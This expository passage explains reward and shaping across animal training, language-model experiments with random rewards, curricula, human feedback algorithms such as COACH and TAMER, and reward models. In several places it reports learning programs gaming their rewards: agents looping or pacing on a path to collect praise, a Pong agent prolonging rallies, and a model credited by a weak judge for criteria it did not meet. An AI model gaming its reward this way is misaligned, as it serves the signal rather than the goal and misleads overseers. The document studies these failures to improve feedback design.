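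Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers to simple arithmetic word problems, and a coin flip decided which answers earned a reward. The researchers then trained both checkpoints on both sets, using the same coin flips. They repeated this 16 times with 500 updates each and tested the trained models on 200 new problems.

| Who wrote the answers | Who learned from them | Accuracy at start | Best run | Average gain |
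|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 points |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 points |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more whichever answers they used. Chen and colleagues' account cannot explain this difference by itself, because the same number of wrong answers happened to earn a reward for both checkpoints. Something about the later checkpoint made it respond differently to the same training.

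The column of best runs makes success look more common than it is. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points and all 16 runs combined gained about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems in the training prompts with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one of 32 runs rose from about 20% to 68.5% on real problems, though the average fell slightly. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run ever tested above 23%. The instruction apparently led the model to write something like mathematics, so the coin-flip rewards had some mathematical behaviour to reinforce.

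Updates that average zero can still change the model. The average is over all the ways the coins might fall, but a single run includes only one of them, so its updates don't cancel exactly and the model drifts. Mao and colleagues show that the amount and direction of this drift depend on the model and the prompts, even though the coin is the same for all of them. The drift may happen to bring out a half-learned skill, but only if the model has one.

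### Reachability

Mao and colleagues call the property they are after *reachability*. For a starting checkpoint θ₀ and a training budget *B*, they define it as

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

Here 𝒜 is any training procedure from a list fixed in advance, 𝒜_B(θ₀) is the model it produces within the budget, and *J* is that model's score on the task. The formula averages the score over the randomness in training and takes the highest average that any procedure on the list can approach. This is close to the second half of the definition of a repertoire, the behaviours a learner would produce with little training. Nobody can try every procedure, but the average gain from any one of them is a lower bound on the largest gain the list allows.

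They ran two procedures on 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2, one with correct rewards and one with rewards set by coin flips. They describe three stages of development. Each row below is one of their examples.

| Stage | Training so far | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards | Best gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 | 4.3 | 10.5 |
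| Autodidactic (self-taught) | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 85.9 | 26.8 | 64.0 |

The dormant model barely improves even with a perfect reward, like the puppies that never sat. The receptive model starts at 2.5% but learns very well from correct rewards.

The autodidactic stage is not well established. Mao and colleagues tested 12 checkpoints from mid-training, and random rewards lowered the average score at four of them and raised it by more than 10 points at only three. A second model, OLMo-3, responded to random rewards only late in mid-training, and the much smaller SmolLM2 did not respond at any checkpoint they tested.

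Two checkpoints in the scan show why a test score is a poor measure of what a learner is ready to learn. OLMo-2 solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems after 462 billion tokens and the same share after 839 billion. Mao and colleagues trained each checkpoint four times with the same correct reward. Runs from the earlier checkpoint averaged about 5% and reached 8.5% at best, while runs from the later one averaged about 31% and reached 55% at best. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint beat the best from the earlier one.

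The two checkpoints may still have differed, because the 3.5% covers only the answer each model gives when it chooses the most likely token at every step. One of them could have produced correct answers more often when sampling at random, which is what matters for a learner that trains on its own samples.

Random rewards would not have distinguished these checkpoints either. None of the eight coin-flip runs from either one scored above 4.5%. Only training with a reward for correct arithmetic showed that the later checkpoint was ready to learn arithmetic. Readiness also depends on the task. The earlier checkpoint, which was very poor at arithmetic, went from 3% to 97.5% when it trained with correct rewards on questions about who lives in which city.

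### Is a correct reward necessary?

Gains from random rewards refute the strong claim that a learner can improve at a task only if the reward contains information about which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that their coin-flip rewards contain no such information, so replacing the answer key with a different one would not change any training run.

The proof covers the training but not the choice of which run to report. Finding the run that reached 80% requires testing all 16 against the correct answers. Mao and colleagues calculate that choosing among eight runs can add at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3), which is enough to pick the one good model out of eight. A developer who trained with coin flips and kept the best result would still rely on an exact standard to choose the model after training.

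Without that selection, random rewards are a very weak way to teach. Over all 96 random-reward runs from the mid-training checkpoints, accuracy rose by an average of about 3.7 points. Over the 48 runs with correct rewards from the same checkpoints, it rose by 76. (Adding random errors to an otherwise correct reward is a much milder change, since right answers then still earn more on average.)

Even in the successful runs, coin-flip rewards had often brought out the arithmetic without teaching the model to follow the formatting instruction. The prompt asked for the final answer on a separate line in a particular format, but the main scoring method accepted the right number almost anywhere. Fifteen of the 96 runs finished at 50% or more by this method, but 11 of those 15 scored zero when Mao and colleagues counted only answers in the requested format.

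These results suggest that a rough reward, or just a better prompt, may be enough when the learner can already do the task but seldom does. They give much less reason for optimism about a task that is new to the learner, such as Wu and colleagues' random calculations. They also make it harder to tell whether a new reward is any good. If it raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 20 points, random rewards would have raised the score about as much. *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several families of models and including a run with meaningless rewards for comparison.

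## Building a behaviour the learner does not yet show

Coin-flip rewards mostly helped models that could nearly do the task. To teach a missing behaviour, a trainer has to build on something the learner already does. Animal trainers do this by shaping, which means rewarding rough approximations to the target and raising the standard as the animal improves. According to Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping*, B. F. Skinner first tried shaping by hand in 1943, when he and two students, one of them Keller Breland, taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball with its beak.

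### The trainer's procedure

In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner explains the method to readers who want to try it at home. In his first exercise, a dog learns to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. If the dog just sits there, the trainer starts by rewarding any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer rewards it for turning towards the cupboard, then only for moving closer, and then for any movement that brings its nose near the handle. The dog already does each of these things now and then by the time the trainer requires it, and each makes the next more likely, since a dog that faces the cupboard is more likely to walk up to it. Skinner says even a beginner usually needs no more than five minutes.

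If the trainer waits too long for the dog to step closer, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and Skinner advises getting that behaviour back first. Trainers who prepare monkeys for veterinary procedures follow the same rule. In *Behavioral Training in First-Generation Long-Tailed Macaques*, a trainer returned to the previous stage whenever a monkey lost a step it had learned or could not manage the next one. Sessions often began slightly below the monkey's latest level and usually ended with a few successes at that level.

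Trainers have quicker ways to get a first example of a behaviour. *Capturing* means waiting until the animal does the whole behaviour unprompted and then rewarding it. *Luring* means leading the animal into position, as the Auburn trainer did by holding a ball over a dog's head. *A Case Study on the Behavioural Effect of Positive Reinforcement Training* describes how a trainer combined methods with miniature pigs. The trainer captured a pig's touch on a target stick, moved the stick away so that the pig followed it, and then rewarded the pig only when it followed for longer and longer. With pigs that hesitated to approach the stick, the trainer shaped the touch as well.

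A trainer builds a longer performance by teaching its parts and joining them into a *chain*, a sequence in which each action produces the cue for the next. In *Migratory Sleeplessness in the White-Crowned Sparrow*, sparrows first earned seed by pecking the correct one of three lit keys. The researchers then required two correct pecks in order, and later three. The lights changed colour after each correct peck. Skinner reports that pigeons, chickens, cats and small dogs have learned tunes of four or five notes on a toy piano in much the same way.

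A trainer can also teach the last action first and then add earlier ones in front of it. *Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* compares this *backward chaining* to temporal-difference learning, a type of algorithm in which the value of a reward spreads back, one step at a time, to the situations before it. The advantage of backward chaining is that each new action leads into a sequence the animal already knows how to finish.

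### Marking the right instant

Skinner warns that a delay of even one second destroys much of a reward's effect, and nobody can get food to a dog that quickly. So he recommends a toy noisemaker called a cricket, a forerunner of today's clickers. The trainer repeatedly sounds it and tosses a piece of food until the dog turns to the food as soon as it hears the noise. From then on, the trainer can use the sound to mark the moment the dog raises its head. Skinner also warns against sounding the cricket while the dog is close by and facing the trainer, because that rewards begging.

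Researchers disagree about why a click should work. Dorey and Cox (2018), in *Function matters*, distinguish three functions: the click may draw attention to the action just before it, bridge the gap until the food arrives, or become rewarding in its own right. By their count, four out of five controlled studies found that adding a click or a similar signal did not speed up learning. In the fifth, goats did learn faster, but they also heard a separate tone after mistakes. Gilchrist and colleagues found no advantage for the clicker in three experiments with puppies. In the sitting experiment, puppies that got only food learned to sit for longer than those that heard a spoken sound before the food, and the clicker group came in between.

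Lazarowski and colleagues found that a marker helped detection dogs learn, especially when the reward was late or the dog was working at a distance. This need not conflict with the earlier results, because food came soon after the click in the studies that Dorey and Cox reviewed. A marker probably helps when the trainer cannot deliver the reward in time and adds little otherwise. Its usefulness also depends on how quickly the trainer reacts, since a late click may mark the dog lowering its head rather than raising it.

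### A Dalmatian and two dolphins

Skinner's article claimed that a reader could teach a dog to raise its head and turn in a kind of dance within a single session. Peterson suspects that Skinner had never trained a dog this way himself. Joseph Roddy, a writer for *LOOK* magazine, asked for a demonstration and brought a young Dalmatian called Agnes. He wanted the dog to "run up the wall".

Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge how high Agnes had reached, and he used the photographer's flash as the marker, after pairing it with cubes of beef. Stale Cheerios' *Shaping challenges*, an animal trainer's account, describes how he first rewarded Agnes for approaching the wall or looking at it, then for raising her head, then her head and shoulders, and so on until she jumped. It took him less than 20 minutes.

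Peterson thinks Skinner was both clever and lucky. Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, so Agnes was closer to the desired behaviour than many dogs would have been. The stripes may also have given her something to jump at. A modern trainer would provide that deliberately, by teaching the dog to touch a target and then moving the target up the wall, which Peterson guesses would have taken five or ten minutes. The demonstration is good evidence that shaping can be fast with a dog that already likes to jump.

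Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly's 1969 "creative porpoise" study grew out of shows at Sea Life Park in Hawaii. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, recall that trainers wanted to show audiences how training begins, so they picked a new behaviour to reward at each show. Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, started to offer new behaviours on her own. In the first, she swam fast, rolled onto her back and coasted across the tank with her tail in the air.

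The researchers then tried to repeat the result with Hou, a young dolphin with no experience of experiments. They planned to reward a new type of movement in each session, counting any movement that was not part of normal swimming. Early on, when they stopped rewarding an ordinary leap, Hou repeated a circuit of leaping and swimming 25 times in 12.5 minutes, then stopped and laid her head on the edge of the pool. On the 16th day she suddenly became very active and did 44 mid-air flips, mixed with old tricks and three other actions nobody had seen from her before. Training ended after 33 sessions because her movements had become too complicated for the trainers to tell apart and describe.

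Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, argues that the original report leaves it doubtful whether a trainer can reward novelty itself, though behaviour analysts often cite the study as proof. The trainers sometimes had to reward old actions to keep Hou working. Pryor and Chase also acknowledge that animals tend to vary their behaviour when they get fewer rewards, so some of Hou's variety may have come from getting fewer fish rather than from rewards for novelty.

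The trainers could not have listed Hou's target actions in advance. They relied on a loose definition of novelty and on three people watching each session. Pryor and Chase also describe an experiment in which a computer applied a more exact rule to budgerigars, rewarding a call if it differed enough from up to three previous calls. The birds mostly changed and recombined calls they already had, though one met the requirement by pecking the wall.

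### How much a rising standard saves

Suppose the heights of a dog's jumps are normally distributed, with an average of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the trainer wants 40 cm. If the trainer rewards only jumps that reach the target, which is four standard deviations above the average, the dog will get a reward about once in 31,600 jumps. Rewarding any jump at least one standard deviation above the dog's current average raises that to about once in six.

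If ten rewards raise the average by 5 cm and the trainer keeps the bar one standard deviation above the average as it rises, the dog earns ten rewards in about 63 jumps. Raising the average from 20 cm to 40 cm takes four such stages, or about 250 jumps and 40 rewards. By the end, half of the dog's jumps reach the original target.

If ten rewards for the exact target also raised the dog's average by 5 cm, the dog would need about 316,000 jumps to gain the first 5 cm and fewer than 8,000 to gain the other 15 cm. The first 5 cm would take so many jumps because the dog almost never earns the exact reward at the start.

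The bar for a reward can be higher or lower than one standard deviation above the average jump. The trade-off below assumes that each reward moves the average a fixed fraction of the way towards the rewarded jump. That fraction is about 6.6%, chosen to reproduce the figures above.

| Height of the bar | Jumps that earn a reward | Treats needed | Jumps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the current average | 50% | 76 | 150 |
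| One standard deviation above | 16% | 40 | 250 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.3% | 26 | 1,130 |

A low bar takes fewer jumps but more food than a high one. Skinner recommends pieces of food so small that 30 or 40 hardly affect the animal's hunger, and that many would be just about enough for the middle row of the table.

These numbers depend on three generous assumptions: the dog can physically jump 40 cm, its average height keeps moving toward the rewarded jumps, and its jumps stay as varied as they were. If training makes the jumps more alike and the standard deviation falls to 2.5 cm, a bar 5 cm above the average is two standard deviations away, and ten rewards take about 440 jumps instead of 63.

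For this to work, a high jump must also be more or less a low jump with extra effort. If the dog can clear 30 cm only with a run-up, rewarding it for better and better standing jumps may train the wrong technique. Rewarding B as a step towards C in the A/B/C example had the same problem.

The least realistic assumption is that unrewarded jumps have no effect. Five out of six jumps in this programme get no reward, and a real dog might start to jump lower or give up.

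### When raising the standard fails

*Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) studied this problem with a simulated learner that had to perform a sequence of actions in a set order. A simple teacher first rewarded one correct action, then two, and added another whenever the learner was succeeding often enough. This worked when an untrained learner had an 18% chance of getting each new action right. At 14% it failed completely, and the learner lost the actions it had already mastered.

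The program values each action partly by what usually comes next. Suppose it has learned five actions and the teacher now requires six. The program performs the first five correctly, gets the sixth wrong and receives no reward. The value of the fifth action falls, then that of the fourth, and so on back towards the first. If the sixth action succeeds often enough, increases spread back in the same way and restore the values. Below a success rate of about 15%, the increases come too late to restore them.

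The dog in the jump example earned a reward 16% of the time, which is close to this limit. But the limit comes from one kind of simulated learner, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a dog. In this model, backward chaining should avoid much of the damage, because a learner that fails at a new first action never reaches the actions it has already practised and so does not unlearn them. The trainer would need to be able to start the learner partway through the sequence, which is easier with a computer game than with a dolphin.

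Tong and colleagues also used a planning algorithm to find a nearly optimal teacher, which repeatedly returned to easier tasks before raising the difficulty again. They condensed its behaviour into a simpler rule: make the task harder when the success rate is high, keep the difficulty the same while the rate is still improving, and make the task easier when the rate starts to fall. Unlike the puppy study's rule, which makes the task easier after two failures, this one keeps the difficulty the same even if the learner fails often, as long as it is getting better.

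A large increase can stall learning, while very small ones waste time because the teacher has to check the learner's performance after each. In another version, the teacher therefore adjusts the size of the increases as it goes. Tong and colleagues tested this only on programs, but they point out that researchers already do something similar by hand when they teach mice to run down virtual corridors. The researchers lengthen the corridor gradually and often have to shorten it again, and the training takes weeks or months.

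### Curricula and demonstrations for machines

In machine learning, a *curriculum* is a planned sequence of easier tasks. Tong and colleagues used PPO to train a neural network to follow a scent trail full of bends and gaps, with one reward at the far end. When the network trained only on the hardest trails, it never reached the end within the time allowed, so it never earned a reward. With six levels of difficulty and the adaptive teacher, it learned the full task. The simple teacher, which only increased the difficulty, did almost as well here, though its learner forgot more during training.

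Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, calculate how quickly the problem grows. Their learner makes *T* two-way choices and changes only if all of them are right, which happens once in 2^*T* attempts if it guesses. With a learning rate η, the time it needs is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{2^{\,T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)}$$

Going from 8 choices to 12 therefore makes learning almost ten times slower.

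Lee and colleagues also consider tasks that combine several rules, such as "if both lights are red, press right". A learner that first masters each rule separately, using a separate reward for each, learns the combined task faster and copes better with noise than one that trains on the combination from the start. It spends most of its training time on the separate rules. The model gives each rule its own network, so practising one cannot interfere with another, which may make combining rules look easier than it usually is.

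Rewards for intermediate steps have also helped robots learn. The World Economic Forum's *Old dog training methods teach robots new tricks* reports that a team at Johns Hopkins University taught a robot to stack blocks in two days instead of the usual month. The robot earned points for constructive actions and nothing for knocking over a stack, an idea the study's lead author took from training his dog. The team also trained the robot in simulation first, which accounts for some of the time saved.

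Programmers can avoid much of the early trial and error by showing the learner what to do. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a commercial video game in which a character starts about ten seconds' walk from three launch pads. A program that pressed buttons at random never reached a pad. A network trained to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play reached one 56% of the time, which rose to 89% after further training on 300 selected recordings. A network trained only on those 300 recordings failed about twice as often as the one trained on both.

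Jelley and colleagues used reinforcement learning only after this, to make the network go to one particular pad. They trained a second model to predict which of two attempts was preferable, and after about 100 comparisons it was right on more than 90% of new pairs. They used its scores as rewards for REINFORCE, and the network learned to go consistently to the chosen pad. Reinforcement could work here because the network was already visiting all three pads.

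Nobody wrote a reward function for walking across the island, but a program, rather than people, generated the preferences using an exact rule. It ranked reaching the chosen pad above reaching another, reaching any pad above reaching none, and faster attempts above slower ones. The experiment shows how imitation can provide a range of behaviours for reinforcement to select from, but it does not show that vague human preferences would have worked equally well.

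Pretraining does the same for language models on a much larger scale, and more pretraining was the main reason OLMo became much more responsive to correct rewards.

A designer can also keep the task the same and change the reward during training, whereas classical potential-based shaping adds a fixed bonus. Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of methods for changing the reward, including novelty bonuses that fade as the learner gets used to its surroundings, live feedback from people, and rewards that draw on large pretrained models. Nobody has worked out in general how fast a reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

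A clicker is less useful for training machines, because a program can attach a reward to any step without delay. But someone still has to know which step to reward. Jelley and colleagues rewarded whole attempts, so a wrong turn on the way to the right pad got the same credit as every other step. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, by a neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years, suggests that people who rate a language model's answers should mark the point where its reasoning went right or wrong. The model could then try again from just before the mistake. This is a proposal for researchers to test.

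### Has the trainer avoided specifying the goal?

Defenders of the repertoire view can point out that nobody in the animal cases wrote down the finished behaviour. "Run up the wall" does not specify how high or how often, and Skinner only had to see whether Agnes had passed a stripe. The trainer in the jump example compares each jump with the dog's recent ones, which is much easier than defining a good jump. One mistaken reward moves the average jump by perhaps half a centimetre, and the trainer can correct the error later. Hou's trainers did not need to know what they would reward until they saw it.

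A defender of the specification view would answer that the trainer still specifies a great deal over the course of training. The exact reward for jumping needs only one number, 40 cm, while the shaped version needs about 250 decisions, most of them decisions not to reward a jump. The trainer also has to know the goal to make these decisions, since nobody would reward a dog for looking at a wall without having a jump in mind. Similarly, someone had to rank the adaptive teacher's tasks by difficulty and define success on the last one. Skinner thought that the trainer's skill limited his piano-playing animals as much as their own did.

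A trainer can even turn these judgements into a formula. Galbicka's *Shaping in the 21st century* recommends percentile schedules, which reward a response if it ranks high enough among the learner's recent responses. Rewarding the top sixth of a dog's jumps is one such rule. It is exact, and a computer could apply it, but it does not include the figure of 40 cm. Whether it specifies the goal depends partly on how "specify" is defined.

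The second answer seems right about how much the trainer has to know, but the first is right that shaping requires less than an exact reward function. A trainer who shapes must be able to tell which of two attempts is closer to the target, and to recognise the target when it appears, but doesn't need a fixed function that scores every possible behaviour correctly. Even this is too much in some cases. Hou's training, for example, stopped when her trainers could no longer tell one movement from another.

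A series of small judgements can also teach a behaviour that nobody intended. Skinner gives the example of a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. As she gets used to each new volume, she answers only louder calls, and the child gets louder again. She is raising the standard step by step, much as Skinner did with the dog's head, but without knowing that she is training the child. His remedy is for her to answer most calls made in an acceptable tone and none of the annoying ones, so she first has to decide what tone is acceptable.

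## Adjusting feedback as the learner changes

A trainer who raises the standard in steps may reward a 25 cm jump on Monday and ignore the same jump on Thursday. Skinner did this deliberately, but people with no training plan seem to do something similar. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing a patch of green squares. After each step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 to +50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

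The dog wasn't really learning. In its first two runs, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long route around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the alright route, so all the workers were scoring the same first step. On average, they gave it +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

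A reward function that depends only on the step would give it the same score in all three groups. MacGlashan and colleagues call the trainers' feedback *policy-dependent* because it depends on how the learner was behaving before. Researchers had already noticed that trainers give less feedback as a learner improves. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not a change from reward to punishment. Individual scores varied widely, and only the bad-dog group differed reliably from the other two.

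### Comparing an action with what the learner usually does

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the *advantage function*, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here *Q* is the return a learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy π. *V* is the return it can expect if it just follows π from *s*. The difference measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

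Suppose a learner has three actions, worth 1, 2 and 3. The table gives the advantage of each for three different policies.

| What the learner usually does | Average | Worst action (1) | Middle action (2) | Best action (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Half worst, half best | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Always the best | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The middle action gets +1 when the learner always chooses the worst action, and −1 when it always chooses the best. A trainer who gives feedback like this is shaping. The feedback for the best action also shrinks as the learner chooses it more often. If the learner chooses the best action 90% of the time and the worst 10%, its average is 2.8 and the best action gets only +0.2, so the trainer can gradually stop giving feedback without deciding that training is over.

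A defender of the specification view could point out that the values 1, 2 and 3 never change. The trainer has a fixed scale and reports each action's value minus a moving average. The REINFORCE formula in the first section does the same subtraction, so for a single decision like this one, the fixed values and the changing advantages produce the same expected update.

That is a good reply if people really give advantages, but they do so only roughly. The alright dog had always taken the alright route, so its step should have scored about 0, but it scored −18.3. The good dog's step should have scored lowest of the three but didn't, though that difference may be due to chance. Perhaps people were annoyed with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback.

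### When the learner adds the feedback up

Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat any number they receive as part of a return to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people's feedback is suitable for this. In their experiment, a dog starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and should reach a house in the top right by walking up the left side and along the top. It must stay out of the other four squares, which are a garden.

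In the first experiment, 39 people scored 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 to +1. Together, the steps covered every possible move. A dog could go up twice and right once, then turn down through the garden and return to the start. It would lose points for entering the garden but gain points for the three correct steps and for leaving the garden. By people's average scores, one lap would be worth +1.20, so a dog that maximised its return would keep going round and never enter the house, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle.

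Of the 39 people, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so most did not think the scoldings would outweigh the praise. Ho and colleagues applied people's own judgements of this kind to the loops through the garden and found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth exploiting. About 16 of them rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing back and forth. An earlier report of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), identified only one person whose scores followed the pattern that suits a reward maximiser.

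People cut their rewards as a dog improved, but slowly. In another experiment, 37 people watched one dog improve over several days, take the correct route perfectly for two days and then walk the loop, for which they gave it +0.67. A different group, who saw seven perfect days, gave +0.19 for the loop, which is not reliably different from zero. They still gave about 0.4 for each correct step before the last one.

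Exact advantages would not have caused this problem. The advantage of a step equals its immediate reward plus γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*), which is the formula for potential-based shaping with the learner's expected return as the potential. Advantages computed for any given policy therefore leave the best policy unchanged, and a dog that already takes the best route earns 0 for each correct step. People's feedback for correct steps also moves toward 0 as the dog improves, but it stays too positive for a learner that adds it up.

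Ho and colleagues then had people teach real learning programs, with 180 people in each of three experiments. Four of the six programs maximised their return. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wanted. One of these started by treating all 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, then raised the probability of those that fitted each piece of feedback. If the feedback were perfectly reliable, praise for going up from the start would rule out half of the policies, because the only other move from there is right.

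People taught all six programs to stay on the path. They usually taught the two inference programs to enter the house as well, but the maximisers often stayed outside, collecting rewards for walking along the path. The teachers saw this but cut those rewards no more than they did for the other programs. In the first of the three experiments, they gave slightly larger rewards to the maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting the rewards. The main results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to keep off a white carpet.

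The maximisers could be taught. A simulated teacher that punished walking backwards or entering the garden, and gave a large reward only for entering the house, taught all six programs in the time allowed. The specification view is therefore partly right about learners of this kind, because their teacher has to think about loops that keep earning reward, and most people don't. However, the teachers were online workers. A professional animal trainer would probably notice sooner that a dog was pacing for treats, and a real dog would also get full.

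Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Social is special* that people use rewards mainly as messages about which actions are right. They give the example of Allen, who writes in short, clear sentences because his mentor praises them, and keeps doing so after the mentor stops reading his work. Allen may have taken the praise as information about good writing and come to enjoy writing that way. If he had only wanted the praise, he would have had no reason to continue.

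### Reading feedback as a judgement

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a program that treats feedback as a comment on the action. It learns to predict the feedback a person would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up the feedback it expects later, so the chance to collect more praise by walking in circles does not raise an action's score. Knox and colleagues think ignoring later feedback is reasonable because a person who criticises a move in checkers has usually thought about where the move will lead.

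People taught TAMER to play Tetris well enough to clear about 66 lines a game by its third game. Three of the four other learning programs in the comparison were still playing at random after 100 games, but those three eventually did far better than TAMER, clearing between about 3,000 and 586,000 lines. Human feedback made learning much faster but limited how good the program became.

TAMER assumes that feedback on a given action stays roughly the same, but Knox and colleagues had seen that trainers are less consistent. Trainers usually accept a range of policies as good enough, and the range may widen when they get bored or narrow when the learner does better than expected.

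MacGlashan and colleagues use a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to show how adjusting feedback can go wrong. They wanted it to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first rewarded staying with a burst of button presses, which TAMER added together into one large value. Later they showed the robot both objects, and it correctly stayed. When they rewarded it with a single press, it drove off.

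Suppose TAMER has learned to predict 6 for staying and 4 for moving forward. The trainer then presses once for staying, meaning "still good", but a single press is worth only 1. If TAMER moves its estimate halfway towards that value, the estimate for staying drops to 3.5, below the estimate for moving forward.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) to avoid this. After an action *a* in state *s*, the trainer gives feedback *f*, and the program changes its policy's adjustable numbers θ by

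$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot f \cdot \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

The gradient ∇π is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. Dividing by the action's probability compensates for the learner trying rare actions less often. This is the REINFORCE update, with the trainer's feedback in place of the reward or return. A single press for staying always makes staying more likely, however many presses the learner received for it before.

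If the average feedback on each action equals its advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. The feedback can also be too high or too low, as long as the error is the same for every action in a given state. For example, a trainer who takes 5 points off everything still produces the right expected update. So if people were equally harsh about everything the alright dog might have done, the −18.3 would not necessarily make COACH's expected update wrong. But the guarantee still requires the trainer to get the differences between actions right, including their long-term effects, so it doesn't prove that rough feedback is enough.

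The robot experiment is the evidence that rough feedback can work. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, using a camera image that the trainer could not see. The trainer gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4 by pressing buttons on a game controller. Because people take a moment to react, the program applied each press mainly to what the robot was doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and less to what it did before that. The effect of a +1 or −1 press halved with about every half second further back, while the effect of a +4 press took almost four minutes to halve, so one +4 press could reward a whole sequence of movements.

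The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then pressed the +4 button. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball, much as a dog learns to sit without a lure. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed to learn this one or to go back and forth between the two objects.

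The comparison is a demonstration rather than a careful measurement, since the only trainer was one of COACH's designers and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how often each program succeeded. TAMER failed with the lure more because it could not reward a long sequence of past actions at once than because of policy-dependent feedback. The robot's version of COACH also used a slightly different update. Still, nobody wrote a reward function for any of the five behaviours, and the trainer corrected the feedback just by watching the robot.

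### Asking people to compare attempts

No one can sit beside a program with a controller for millions of steps. In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-workers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that needs much less of a person's time. The person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to assign rewards that agree with these choices. If the rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip with probability

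$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The program trains on these rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning, and people keep comparing new clips of its behaviour as it improves. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Comparisons avoid some of the trouble with a moving standard. In the example with values of 1, 2 and 3, a person prefers the middle action to the worst and the best to the middle, whatever the learner usually does. But the attempts people see change during training. When Christiano and co-workers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program learning the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. The early clips had given the reward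 model too little information about how a better player might behave.

Language model developers adopted the method. For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and used the latest versions of the model to generate the answers, because a reward model becomes less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. The reward function stayed fixed during each round of training but changed over the project. It only had to be right about the kinds of answers the model was currently producing, which is weaker than the specification view's requirement.

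More recently, developers have replaced much of this human feedback with automatic checks. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that most open reasoning models now rely on training with a verifier. In medicine and open-ended writing, where a program can't simply check the answer, developers often have another language model judge it against a list of criteria called a rubric.

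An automatic judge can also become less reliable as the learner changes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge graded a model's answers to medical questions during training. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% over the course of training. There was no such trend with a stronger judge. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors on the learner's own answers at the start and end of training.

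### Rewards that adapt to the user

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a more ambitious version of this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future AI to learn mostly from the results of its own actions rather than from human data. Its rewards would come from measurable things in the world, such as exam results or profits, and a neural network would combine these signals according to what the user wants. For someone who asks to get fitter, it might use heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the network to "identify and correct any misalignment". A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a large amount of automatic learning.

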